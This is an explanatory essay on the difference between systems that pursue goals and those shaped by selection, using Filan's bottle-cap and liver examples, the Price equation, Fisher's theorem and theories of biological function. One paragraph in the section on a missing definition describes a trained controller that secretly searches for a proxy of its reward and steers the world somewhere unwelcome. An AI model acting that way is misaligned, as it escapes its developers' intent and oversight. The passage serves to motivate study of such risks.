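# Explaining what a system achieves by the process that made it, not by a goal of its own

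## The liver and the bank balance: a useful effect without a goal

A thing can reliably bring about a result without having that result as a goal. Hearts move blood and bottle caps keep water in bottles, and neither tries to. When somebody asks why a thing suits a result so well, one answer is that the thing works towards it, as a hungry fox works at getting food. Another is that whatever made the thing favoured that result, or favoured another result from which the first one follows. People easily confuse the two explanations because both fit the same behaviour in ordinary conditions, but they predict different behaviour when conditions change.

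Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, described the confusion concisely in an August 2018 blog post, "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers". An optimiser is, loosely, something that drives some quantity up or down. Filan criticised a type of definition that identifies optimisers by the difference they make. On this type of definition, a system optimises an objective G to the extent that the world scores much higher on G with the system present than with it absent or acting randomly.

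The definition is appealing because it classifies chess players correctly and doesn't require examining anyone's brain. If someone who moves at random replaces a good chess player, that side starts losing, as the definition requires.

Filan counted a definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, as one of this type. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky ranks the possible outcomes by an agent's preferences and asks what fraction are at least as good as the one that came about. A smaller fraction means more optimisation. The base-two logarithm of one over the fraction gives the amount in bits, so an outcome in the best millionth represents about 20 bits. The comparison is again with a world in which nothing was optimising.

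### The cap and the liver

If someone removes the lid of a water bottle, loosens it or drills a hole in it, the water eventually gets out, by evaporation or because somebody knocks the bottle over. The lid therefore makes "water in the bottle" score far higher than it otherwise would, so by the definition the lid is optimising for that. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, because the lid is a rigid object and the optimiser is whoever designed it. He credits the example to Abram Demski, who came up with it while the two were discussing the idea.

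Filan did not find this counterexample very compelling, because Yudkowsky would describe something as optimising only when there is no better description that leaves optimisation out. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" covers the facts, and "it wants to land heads" adds nothing. A bottle cap is likewise easiest to describe as a stiff object of a certain shape, so it does not count as an optimiser.

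A problem with the condition is that it depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky himself calls it more epistemic than physical, and grants that a powerful enough mind could model human brains as moving parts without needing to mention what people want. But people would still want things even if someone had such a model. Filan similarly objects that a program that optimises badly, in complicated ways that anyone with the source code can predict, should surely still count as an optimiser.

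So he offers a second case, his own liver. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning money. His bank balance is much higher than it would be without the liver, so the liver is an optimiser of his bank balance under the definition.

This is the stronger case for two reasons. A liver is complicated and hard to describe, so nobody can dismiss it with a one-line mechanical description, as they can with the cap. The liver also meets a tougher standard than "better than nothing". Filan points out that if the rest of his body kept working as it does, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do instead that would make him much richer, so it looks close to the best possible liver for having money. Yet the sensible account of what it does is the textbook one, that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and supplies chemicals for digestion. Filan holds to this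 even though he thinks the textbook account is less precise than "whatever maximises the balance". His reason for thinking so is presumably that maximising the balance would in principle fix every detail of the liver's behaviour, while "breaks down toxins" leaves a lot open.

He accepts that his liver and his money are connected, and he explains the connection in two parts, neither of which requires the liver to have a goal of making money. First, evolution made the liver, and evolution was "sort of" an optimisation process for creatures that reproduce a lot, which has much to do with his having money. Second, the liver sort of optimises some aspects of digestion, and he has to digest food to stay alive and earn money.

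The first part is imprecise. Livers are far older than banks, so evolution cannot have kept them for their effect on bank balances. Commenters on the post tried to repair the definition by counting whatever lies "downstream" of an optimiser, but this still leaves open which of a liver's many effects the upstream process favoured.

### A player who fails the definition

The cap and the liver meet the definition but are not optimisers. Filan later noticed that he could also build the reverse case, an optimiser that fails the definition, by borrowing a device from the philosophy of moral responsibility. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* starts from the claim that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, challenge that claim. In the example, Alice considers whether to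 kill Bob, decides to, and shoots him. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never fired, so she seems responsible for the killing even though she could not have avoided it.

In Filan's version, he is playing Go. He imagines what would follow from various moves and picks those that make a win more likely, and he is fairly good at it. Shin Jinseo, one of the great Go masters, is standing behind him unnoticed. If Filan begins to play terribly, or dies, Shin will take over and play better than Filan could. So if Filan were removed, or his parts were shuffled at random, his side would become *more* likely to win. G(present) is below G(absent), so by the definition he is not optimising for a win, and if anything he is optimising for a loss, even though he is searching for winning moves.

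A commenter on the post doubted that this works. If Filan's goal were really for his side to win, anything short of letting Shin play would be a failure. Perhaps he is optimising hard for something else, such as winning by himself or having fun, and those goals do depend on his presence.

The reply is clever, but it works only if we choose the player's goal to fit the conclusion. A player might care only about the result and be willing to hand over the stones at once if he knew who was behind him. He doesn't know, so he plays on, and he is still playing to win. The commenter concedes that mistaken agents are a problem for this approach and gives an example. A woman has spent her life in a room with one button. Everything she has learned tells her that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She presses it regularly because she likes paintings, yet if we judge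 by actual consequences, her goal is to destroy art.

Choosing goals after the fact also risks giving everything a goal. The commenter's remedy is to insist that the goals be simple. Evan Hubinger and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on trained programs that are themselves optimisers. They distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour suggests from the objective that its internal workings give it. Arguably even a bottle cap has an objective of the first sort, since it always achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but knowing this is uninformative.

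The definition is therefore neither sufficient (the liver) nor necessary (the Go player). It measures how much a system matters to an outcome, which is often worth knowing, but a system can matter a great deal for quite different reasons.

### Coincidence, pursuit and creation

Sometimes a useful effect is a coincidence. A storm brings a tree down across a stream, and walkers can now cross with dry feet. The trunk happens to be long enough and to lie at the right angle, but nothing arranged this for their benefit.

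By contrast, Alex Flint gives an everyday example of pursuing a goal in *The ground of optimization* (2020). If he moves his sleeping dog a few inches, the dog still finds its way to the water bowl when it wakes up. The old sequence of steps would miss the bowl from the new spot, so the dog takes different steps.

A door key opens one particular front door because a locksmith cut it to fit that lock. The cutting fully explains the fit, and the key stays the same if someone changes the lock.

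Four terms help keep these apart. An *optimiser* here means a system whose own workings search for, or steer towards, high values of some objective. *Pursuit* means changing behaviour when a different behaviour would better reach the outcome, as an optimiser does. A *selecting process* keeps or discards variants according to their results. Natural selection is the main example, and a café's practice of dropping dishes nobody orders is a smaller one. A *creation process* is whatever made a system the way it is, whether selection, training or a designer.

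With these terms the liver is not hard to place. Suppose a medical trial offered a fortune to volunteers with poor liver function. A liver in pursuit of its owner's bank balance would start to slacken. A real liver would carry on as before, because it responds to what is in the blood and nothing in it registers the offer. (The owner might well respond, by taking up drink.)

Pursuit and a creation process can both be present, and usually are when the system is an animal. A dog pursues water, and natural selection made dogs that do. These facts answer separate questions, and neither settles the other. Flint makes this point about a tree that keeps growing towards its full size after somebody cuts off a branch. He argues that natural selection may be how such a tree came to exist, but it doesn't drive this particular tree's growth.

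One definition runs the two together on purpose. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wants to work out what any physical structure prefers, so that an ethical theory can add the preferences up. He treats a possible goal u as a hypothesis about the structure and applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

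P(u) is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure, and it is higher for simpler goals. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. The formula accounts for coincidental effects. Entropy (roughly, disorder) rises around nearly everything, so an agent who wanted more of it would have had countless structures to choose from. Each would have had only a small chance of being chosen, so the probability that any given structure has increasing entropy as its goal stays low.

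But P(structure | u) describes an entity that chooses the structure. Oesterheld acknowledges that he is equating "u is the goal of the structure" with "u was the goal of an entity that chose it". He justifies this by arguing that a purely physical world contains only the structure, with no true intentions behind it, and that the second reading at least describes a process that could have produced the data.

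That may be acceptable for his purpose, but not for explaining livers. An agent who wanted Filan to be rich would have given him a working liver, and so would an agent who wanted him to stay alive or to have children. The formula can distinguish these goals only through P(u), which depends on how simple each goal is. Even if it identified the right goal, the result would be about the imagined agent, and we still wouldn't know whether the liver itself pursues anything.

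Flint thinks the question about the liver has no answer. He calls a person working to make money, together with the economy around them, an "optimizing system" because the whole reliably moves towards a high balance despite obstacles. Asking which part does the optimising is, for him, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He is right that the liver is necessary and that this proves little. But he also allows that some systems do divide, such as a robot moving a vase, where a tiny change to the robot's memory sends the vase somewhere else. An earner seems to divide at least roughly in that way. If someone persuades them to give their savings to charity, they put the same energy and ingenuity into lowering the balance, whereas liver damage only stops the earning. So the liver and the brain differ here, even if neither should be called the optimiser.

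### The missing definition

Filan had a practical reason for wanting a better definition. He pictured a programmer who uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to select a controller, without realising that the controller itself searches for actions that score well on some measure that has so far correlated with the reward. Once in use, the controller might steer the world somewhere unwelcome. The programmer would want to discover this from the code before running it, and a definition that works by comparing outcomes doesn't help with that.

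He therefore asked for one that refers to the internal details of what a system computes. His example was gradient ascent, a procedure that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases its objective. Anyone who reads the procedure can tell that each step improves the objective a little.

When Filan later reviewed the post, he still endorsed it, but as far as he knew nobody had produced such a definition, and he did not think the post had started a fruitful public conversation. Rohin Shah's *AI alignment 2018 2019 review* found that attempts to define optimisation mechanistically have trouble excluding the bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues classify a system as an optimiser if it searches internally, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, reports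 that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. It lists the capped bottle as a difficult case.

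## How selection fits a mechanism to an outcome

Biologists use natural selection to explain why livers keep animals alive, and this explanation doesn't depend on a settled definition of an optimiser. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and that offspring resemble their parents. In a population of grazing animals that eat poisonous berries, for example, some may have livers that clear the poison faster than others.

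The differences come from mutations, which are errors in copying DNA, and from the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Both happen whether or not the result is useful. Eating more berries doesn't make a mutation for faster clearing more likely than one for slower clearing.

Some of the animals then die before they breed. Slow livers are more common among the dead because the poison stays in those animals' bodies for longer. Nobody has to compare or rank the livers for this to happen.

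The survivors pass on copies of their genes, including whichever genes made their livers fast. Copying works the same way for helpful and harmful genes, and a sperm cell carries no record of what its genes did for the father. Fast livers become more common because animals with fast livers had more offspring.

None of this involves looking ahead. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, an introduction to the philosophy of biology, point out that selection cannot incur costs in anticipation of later benefits. Suppose a mutation slows the liver slightly, but would make a far better liver possible once two further mutations arrived. Animals that carry it die more often today, so it will tend to disappear, however good the eventual liver would have been. (Luck sometimes preserves such a mutation, especially in a small population.)

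### How small improvements add up

A single round of selection can only favor some existing livers over others, and no single mutation will produce a working liver from nothing. Complex organs need many rounds of selection, each starting from what the last one left.

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a computer program to show how much difference selection makes. As *Biological constraints as norms in evolution* describes it, the program types a random string of letters and copies it several times with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles a phrase chosen in advance, copies that one in the same way, and repeats the process. Dawkins's phrase was a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, which the program reached in a few dozen generations. Typing new strings at random would in practice never produce the line, because 26 letters and a space can form about 10^40 strings of that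 length.

Unlike natural selection, the program has a finished phrase to compare each string with. A string with ten correct letters survives because it is closer to the line from *Hamlet*, even though it is still gibberish. An early liver had to be useful in the form it then had, because natural selection could not favor it for resembling a later liver.

*The inclusive fitness controversy* argues that biologists need the notion of improvement, because selection accumulates changes only if it systematically favours improvements, and an improvement needs a standard. Since there is no plan of the finished organ to compare against, the usual standard is fitness, meaning expected reproductive success as defined by the model at hand. The simplest measure of fitness is the number of offspring, but it is sometimes a poor one. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the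 Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, prefer to weight each offspring by its expected contribution to the future gene pool, since a parent may do better with fewer young that are more likely to survive.

Fromhage and Houston call the resulting trend "quasi-directed" because the process lacks foresight. They also argue that improvements can accumulate even when a changing environment keeps changing which traits are favored, because some traits are useful across a wide range of conditions. For example, sharp eyes and quick reflexes may continue to help a predator as temperatures change.

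### The Price equation

George Price, an American who came to evolutionary theory after working as a chemist and a science journalist, published a general formula for this kind of change in 1970. In the form that keeps mean fitness on the left, which *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* uses, it reads:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is an individual's value for some character, here the rate at which its liver clears toxins. z̄ is the average over all the parents.
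- Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to offspring.
- w is an individual's fitness, here the number of offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the average number.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and character, which equals the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive if individuals with high z tend to leave more offspring.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between one parent's value and the average value of its own offspring.
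- E(w Δz) is the average of w × Δz over all parents, so parents with many offspring count for more.

Each parent contributes w offspring with an average value of z + Δz, so the new mean is E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄. Subtracting the old mean z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives Price's equation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term on the right selection and the second transmission.

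Suppose half the animals in a population clear toxins at rate 1 and leave one offspring each, and the other half clear them at rate 2 and leave three. Offspring have exactly their parent's rate, so the transmission term is zero.

- Mean rate: (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5
- Mean fitness: (1 + 3) / 2 = 2
- Average of w × z: (1 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 2 = 3.5
- Covariance: 3.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.5
- Change in the mean rate: 0.5 / 2 = 0.25

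The mean rate therefore rises from 1.5 to 1.75. Counting heads gives the same answer, since three of every four offspring are now fast. (Gardner divides each animal's fitness by the mean before he starts, so his covariance would be 0.25 and would give the change directly.)

If the offspring numbers stay the same, the mean rises to 1.9 in the next generation and about 1.96 in the one after. It can't pass 2, because no animal's liver is faster than that. The gains shrink as the slow animals disappear, then stop until a mutation produces a faster liver.

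The equation follows from definitions alone, so it can't predict any of this unless somebody supplies the offspring numbers. Gardner reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. He replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to be told. He values the equation because it defines selection in full generality, which no particular model can do.

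It also helps check verbal summaries like the one that opened this discussion. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) warns that the standard summaries face counterexamples, and a small change to the liver example produces one. If the offspring of fast parents inherit only part of the advantage and clear toxins at 1⅔ on average, the transmission term is half of 3 × (−⅓), or −0.5, which exactly cancels the covariance. The population has variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance, but its mean rate stays at 1.5.

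### A colour that spreads with the faster liver

Suppose again that inheritance is exact, and that every fast liver is also slightly greenish and no slow one is. The colour does nothing. If z is 1 for greenish animals and 0 for the others, the average of w × z is (1 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 2 = 1.5, and subtracting 2 × 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.5, as before. Greenish livers go from half the population to three-quarters in one generation, just as fast livers do. The equation doesn't distinguish the trait that saved lives from the one that came along with it.

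In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There was selection *of* greenish livers, because they became more common, but selection *for* fast clearing, because it caused the extra offspring. Sober illustrated this with a child's toy, a tube divided by layers with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. They all happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects *for* small size.

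An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured it for some effect. Fast clearing in these animals is an adaptation and the colour isn't, even though the two traits have identical records of success. Philosophers who define a trait's function by its history rely on this distinction.

In this population the liver's colour and speed always occur together, so no statistical analysis of offspring numbers could separate their effects. If an animal with a fast liver of the ordinary colour also leaves three offspring, the colour contributes nothing. Without such an animal, a biologist can look at how the liver works and see whether the pigment helps clear toxins.

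A trait can even spread while harming the animals that have it. Gardner (2017) explains in *The purpose of adaptation* how this can happen when relatives interact. Suppose a gene makes an animal give alarm calls, which reduce its own expected offspring by one and increase its partner's by three. If partners are siblings, a carrier is more likely than average to have a partner who also carries the gene and calls. With a relatedness of ½, carriers gain ½ × 3 = 1.5 from their partners' calls and lose 1 through their own. They have 0.5 more expected offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads, although every caller would have had more offspring by keeping quiet.

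For such cases biologists use *inclusive fitness*, which the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. An animal's score includes the effects of its own actions on its partners, weighted by relatedness, and excludes whatever it gains or loses through their actions. The caller's score is −1 + ½ × 3, again 0.5, but now all of it comes from the caller's own behaviour, so the measure once more links the gene's success to what the gene causes.

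### Consequences that happened and consequences that someone imagines

Yudkowsky compares natural selection with a planner, using the example of a squirrel that eats a nut. The squirrel digests the nut and stores some of the energy as fat, which gets it through the winter, and in spring it mates and has young. No squirrel could work out that eating the nut helps it have young, yet squirrels eat nuts as though somebody had. Selection acts through consequences that have already occurred, so no brain has to represent them. In the past, this whole chain of events took place, and squirrels with an appetite for nuts left more descendants.

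A planner acts on consequences that it imagines. Yudkowsky's example is an experiment in which chimpanzees faced a series of locked transparent boxes. Each box held the key to the next, and the last one held food. A second series did not lead to food. The chimpanzees could learn to choose correctly between two keys, one for each series, but they had to trace the series back from the food to a key before opening anything.

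Selection can exploit causal connections too long or obscure for any animal to understand, but it is extremely slow. A simple beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population, and an individual nut tree doesn't last that long. Selection therefore can't build knowledge of a particular tree's location into squirrels, but it can produce squirrels with brains that learn where trees are.

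Learning from rewards falls between the two. An animal that returns to a food because it was filling last time is responding to a past consequence, but such learning works only within the animal's lifetime and only on consequences its body can detect quickly. For example, a young bird adjusts its wingbeats in response to lurching, rather than to their effect on how many eggs it later produces.

The difference matters most for options that nobody has tried. A planner can use a forecast, which may be mistaken, to reject a plan because it seems likely to end badly, or to accept a loss this year for a gain next year. Natural selection involves no forecast, so it can only remove a variant that existed and did worse than its rivals.

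### Selection can lower fitness

A process might still be directed at an outcome without representing it, as gradient ascent is in Filan's example. (Programmers train neural networks with its downhill form, gradient descent.) If natural selection reliably increased some quantity in the same way, that would be a reason to call selection itself an optimiser.

Selection increases a population's mean fitness in some models, but not in all. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured populations as climbing a landscape in which height represents mean fitness. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* lists the conditions for the classic result that mean fitness increases: one gene affects fitness, mating is random, selection acts only through survival, and an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is. If any of these conditions is relaxed, the result no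 longer holds in general. In 1964, for instance, the statistician Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls over time.

The easiest failure to follow is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Let animals meet in random pairs and leave offspring of their own type according to these payoffs:

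| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator leaves | 3 | 0 |
| Defector leaves | 5 | 1 |

When everyone cooperates, the mean number of offspring is 3. A single defector then appears by mutation and leaves 5 offspring, and its type begins to spread. When half the population defects, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring on average and defectors leave 3, so the mean is 2.25. One generation later, two-thirds defect and the mean is about 1.89. The mean keeps falling as cooperators disappear, and reaches 1 when only defectors remain.

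Defectors out-reproduce cooperators at every stage, which lowers mean fitness each time without bad luck or any outside force working against selection. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, give the prisoner's dilemma as one of several games in which each individual does the best it can and the result is poor for everyone. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that selection of this kind maximises any quantity closely related to fitness, let alone mean fitness.

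In this example, mean fitness falls even though natural selection is working normally, and nothing in the process would correct the fall. A procedure designed to climb a gradient would have a bug if it went steadily downhill. So high mean fitness is not a goal of selection.

### Fisher's theorem

One famous result seems to contradict this. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which the rate of increase in a population's fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness can never fall.

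For decades most biologists thought Fisher's fundamental theorem was about the total change in mean fitness, and therefore false in general. In 1972 Price proposed that it covers only the part of the change that Fisher ascribed to natural selection, and on this reading the theorem is true. Fisher called the rest deterioration of the environment.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the two parts fit together. In the generation where half the animals defect, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 3, so the variance is 0.5625. Because generations are separate here, the theorem requires dividing the variance by the mean fitness of 2.25, which gives an increase of 0.25. The share of defectors rises to two-thirds, and mean fitness would rise by 0.25 if each type still left as many offspring as before. But each type leaves fewer, because every animal now meets more defectors, and this lowers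 the mean by about 0.61. The total change is about −0.36.

Nobody disputes this arithmetic. They disagree about whether the 0.25 deserves to be called the effect of natural selection.

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, thinks Fisher's fundamental theorem shows at most a tendency. He and Paternotte explain that mean fitness will increase in a constant environment, but only if "constant" means that every gene variant keeps the same average effect on fitness. Those average effects usually depend on how common the variants are, which selection changes. In his chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, he concludes that the theorem supports only a weak sense in which selection optimises, and that it doesn't give selection an intrinsic tendency to produce adaptation.

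Birch thinks that even this concedes too much. When fitness depends on how common each type is, selection changes the environment by acting, so it can't act in the required constant environment. The claim that selection tends to raise mean fitness is then trivial, because it excludes every case where selection doesn't raise it. This seems right for the prisoner's dilemma, where the 0.25 applies to a world in which defectors become more common but nobody meets more of them.

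The biologist Alan Grafen defends Fisher in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, arguing that the change due to shifting gene frequencies is a simple and robust idea that Fisher explained badly. Gardner goes further and regards the partial result as more useful than a total would be, because it isolates the part of evolution responsible for adaptation.

Gardner gives an example much like the prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours and average fitness falls as selfishness spreads. Someone who asks what would be best for each individual will correctly predict more selfishness, while someone who asks what would be best for the population will wrongly predict more selflessness. In Gardner's view, the models with falling mean fitness therefore refuted the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species, but not the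 idea that individuals are built to maximise their own fitness.

### Organisms as fitness-maximising designs

That is a different claim from Wright's, because it concerns what selection produces. Okasha insists on the difference. His 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* examines "agential thinking", the habit of treating living things as agents with goals. Wilson's review, which has the same title, gives the example of a cactus, which a biologist might treat as an agent that wants to survive and grows spines as its strategy. Okasha calls this type 1 because it treats something that evolved as the agent, whereas type 2 treats natural selection itself as the agent. He thinks type 1 is often justified and type 2 often leads to confusion.

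Even type 1 requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Some plants fail this test because genes in their mitochondria, which pass only through the female line, stop them producing pollen. This male sterility helps those genes spread but does nothing for the plant as a whole. Wilson objects that hardly any organism would meet a strict version of the condition, since most carry some genes of this kind, and he suggests treating unity as a matter of degree. That seems sensible, and most livers would still qualify.

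Okasha and Gardner agree more about type 1 than you would expect from the argument over Fisher, but they justify it differently. Okasha holds that no theorem guarantees well-designed organisms, so any reason to expect them must come from evidence.

Grafen has tried to supply the theory in what he calls the formal Darwinism project. He proves links between changes in gene frequency and the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. For example, he proves that if every individual already has the best available phenotype (physical form and behaviour), then no possible gene is associated with higher fitness and no available alternative would spread.

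Birch shows how little this rules out, using a case that Grafen discusses. Suppose the best phenotype needs two different versions of a gene, A and B, and every animal in the population has one of each. All of them are optimal, but after random mating only half their offspring are AB, while a quarter are AA and a quarter BB. Something similar happens with the sickle-cell gene in people, where one copy protects against malaria and two cause a serious anaemia. Okasha and Paternotte add that Grafen's links would hold even if such genetic obstacles were everywhere and organisms were badly designed as a result. The links are sound, but biologists who expect good design are still assuming that these obstacles are rare or that later mutations get round them.

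Gardner accepts much of this but thinks it misses the point. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, a reply to Okasha's book, Gardner (2019) says that Fisher's theorem matters because it identifies the agent and its goal, and that it was never a prediction of perfect adaptation. To work out the best clearing rate for a liver, a biologist has to decide what "best" means and for whom. Under the theorem, the best rate is the one that maximizes the individual's fitness, or its inclusive fitness if relatives interact. The biologist can then calculate that rate and compare it with real livers. If they differ a lot, the model has usually left out something important about the animal.

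This is a good defence of a research method with a strong record. It doesn't require any organism to have fitness as its goal. Gardner writes that organisms *appear as if* designed to maximise fitness, and he compares the idea of an agent to the perfectly straight lines and point masses of physics, which are useful although nothing in nature matches them.

When a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, he says, a biologist can regard the cell as maximising its own inclusive fitness or as one part of the whole body's response to infection. The cells of a body are clones, so both descriptions yield the same predictions, and he considers them equally valid. Either one works for predicting what selection will favour. But they can't be used to determine what the cell itself is steering towards, because neither depends on how the cell finds the bacterium or what it would do if the bacterium moved.

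## Saying what a trait is for by its history

A biologist can explain how a white blood cell finds a bacterium without explaining why animals have white blood cells. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave this distinction its best-known form in 1961. *Proximate* causes make a mechanism work as it does within an individual's lifetime, and *ultimate* causes are the evolutionary history that left the individual with that mechanism. Mayr's example was a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire and headed south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass that arrived that night and triggered its departure. The ultimate cause was that warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, so selection favoured birds that respond to such cues by leaving.

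In 1963 the animal behaviour researcher Niko Tinbergen turned the two kinds of cause into four questions about any behaviour: what triggers and controls it, how it develops as the animal grows, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. Black-headed gulls, for example, carry broken eggshells away from their nests. Tinbergen's group laid out eggs with and without broken shells nearby, and predators took more of the eggs that had shells beside them. This showed that the habit has a present benefit, without any record of how gulls behaved in the past. Birch (2009) notes in *Teleological Explanation* that Tinbergen warned against confusing a behaviour's function with its evolutionary history. Many philosophers have since deliberately joined the two by defining what a trait is *for* as what it did for earlier animals.

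Biologists also wanted a word for the apparent purposefulness of living things that didn't imply that anyone intended it, and Colin Pittendrigh coined *teleonomy* in 1958. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), he took his inspiration from cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. A mammal that shivers when it cools and sweats when it warms up is goal-directed in the cybernetic sense. Natural selection explains why mammals have the feedback that produces these responses.

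Mayr used "teleonomic" more narrowly. In his classification, which the TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* summarises, teleonomic systems are goal-directed, while merely adapted systems have no goal and exist because they survived. A mammal's temperature control would be teleonomic, and the thickness of its skull merely adapted. Someone who calls a liver teleonomic may therefore mean that it is goal-directed or only that it is useful to the animal.

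### Wright's two clauses

The modern debate about function starts with a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits it with reorienting the subject and regards much of the later work as refinement of Wright's idea. Wright held that the function of X is F if two things are true:

- (a) X is there because it does F.
- (b) F is a consequence of X's being there.

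The first clause separates functions from lucky benefits. Noses hold up glasses, but people don't have noses because noses hold up glasses. The "because" is causal, and in biology the cause lies in the past. Animals have kidneys now because kidneys removed waste from the blood of earlier animals, which helped those animals survive and have offspring with kidneys.

Wright added the second clause to exclude cases like oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it combines with haemoglobin, which satisfies the first clause, but it would be silly to call combining with haemoglobin its function. The case fails the second clause because combining is how the oxygen comes to be in the blood, not a result of its being there.

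Wright meant the analysis to cover designed objects as well as evolved ones, but it is so broad that it also covers some absurd cases. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose that carries chlorine gas. The gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The break meets both clauses of Wright's analysis, even though it isn't for anything. It is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the break.

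### Copies of hearts that pumped

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by saying what kind of history counts. The break in the hose keeps itself in existence, but it isn't a copy of earlier breaks that released gas. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, says roughly that a thing has F as a "proper function" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that actually did F, partly thanks to the features it shares with them, and it exists because they did F.
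- It is the product of something that has F as its own proper function and that normally does F by making things of this kind.

The first condition covers hearts and kidneys, and Millikan applies it to words and customs too. The second covers new things, such as the antibody the immune system makes when someone catches a virus that none of their ancestors met. That antibody has no antibody ancestors, and it takes its function from the system that made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different solution from the philosopher Justin Garson, who counts it as a kind of selection when a body keeps some of its own variants and loses others within a lifetime.

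*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines function by natural selection alone. On this definition, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that raised the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused selection to favour the genes behind it. An effect that helped keep the trait in the population this way is a *selected effect*, and a consequence that did not help is a *further effect*.

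Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping noise, as hearts do now. Animals whose hearts pumped badly died, but a silent heart that pumped equally well would have served its owner equally well. In Sober's sense, there was therefore "selection for" pumping but not for noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but it is a further effect, as is the money in Filan's bank account.

The historical definitions also explain how a trait can fail to perform its function. A badly diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function because it descends from hearts that pumped. Millikan compares it to a can opener that is still a can opener even though no amount of force will make it open a can. If a thing's function depended only on what it can do now, pumping would no longer be the diseased heart's function, and its inability to pump would not count as a failure.

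The philosopher Paul Davies objects that this doesn't work if biologists classify parts by what they do. Something that can't pump would then not be a heart, so it couldn't be a malfunctioning heart. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers by classifying parts by structure as well. That seems enough, since a surgeon can recognise a heart that has stopped.

An older objection is that William Harvey worked out the heart's function in the early seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, so the meaning of "function" can't involve selection. Millikan replies that she is offering a theory of what functions are, as a chemist does when saying that water is H₂O, and not an analysis of what people have in mind when they use the word. Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, add that the atomic number of gold was 79 in Harvey's time, though he didn't know it. Neander thinks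 that analysing concepts is legitimate, but she analyses the concept that biologists use today.

### What a part contributes now

In a 1975 article, Robert Cummins asked how a system manages to do something complicated, rather than how it came to have its parts. On his account, a part has the function of doing F, relative to some capacity of the whole system, if it can do F and a good explanation of that capacity relies on that ability.

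The body can deliver oxygen to its tissues because the lungs load oxygen into the blood and the heart pumps the blood round. The heart can pump, in turn, because its chambers contract and its valves stop blood flowing back. Neither step of this explanation involves ancestors, and the same method works for a car engine.

What counts as a function depends on which capacity the investigator chooses to explain. If the capacity is a doctor's ability to detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope, the heart's noise has a function. If it is Filan's ability to earn a living, his liver has a function. Millikan points out that clouds have the function of making rain, relative to the water cycle's capacity to keep soil moist, although clouds have no purpose. She calls this *functioning as* something, and thinks it is a perfectly good notion but different from having a purpose.

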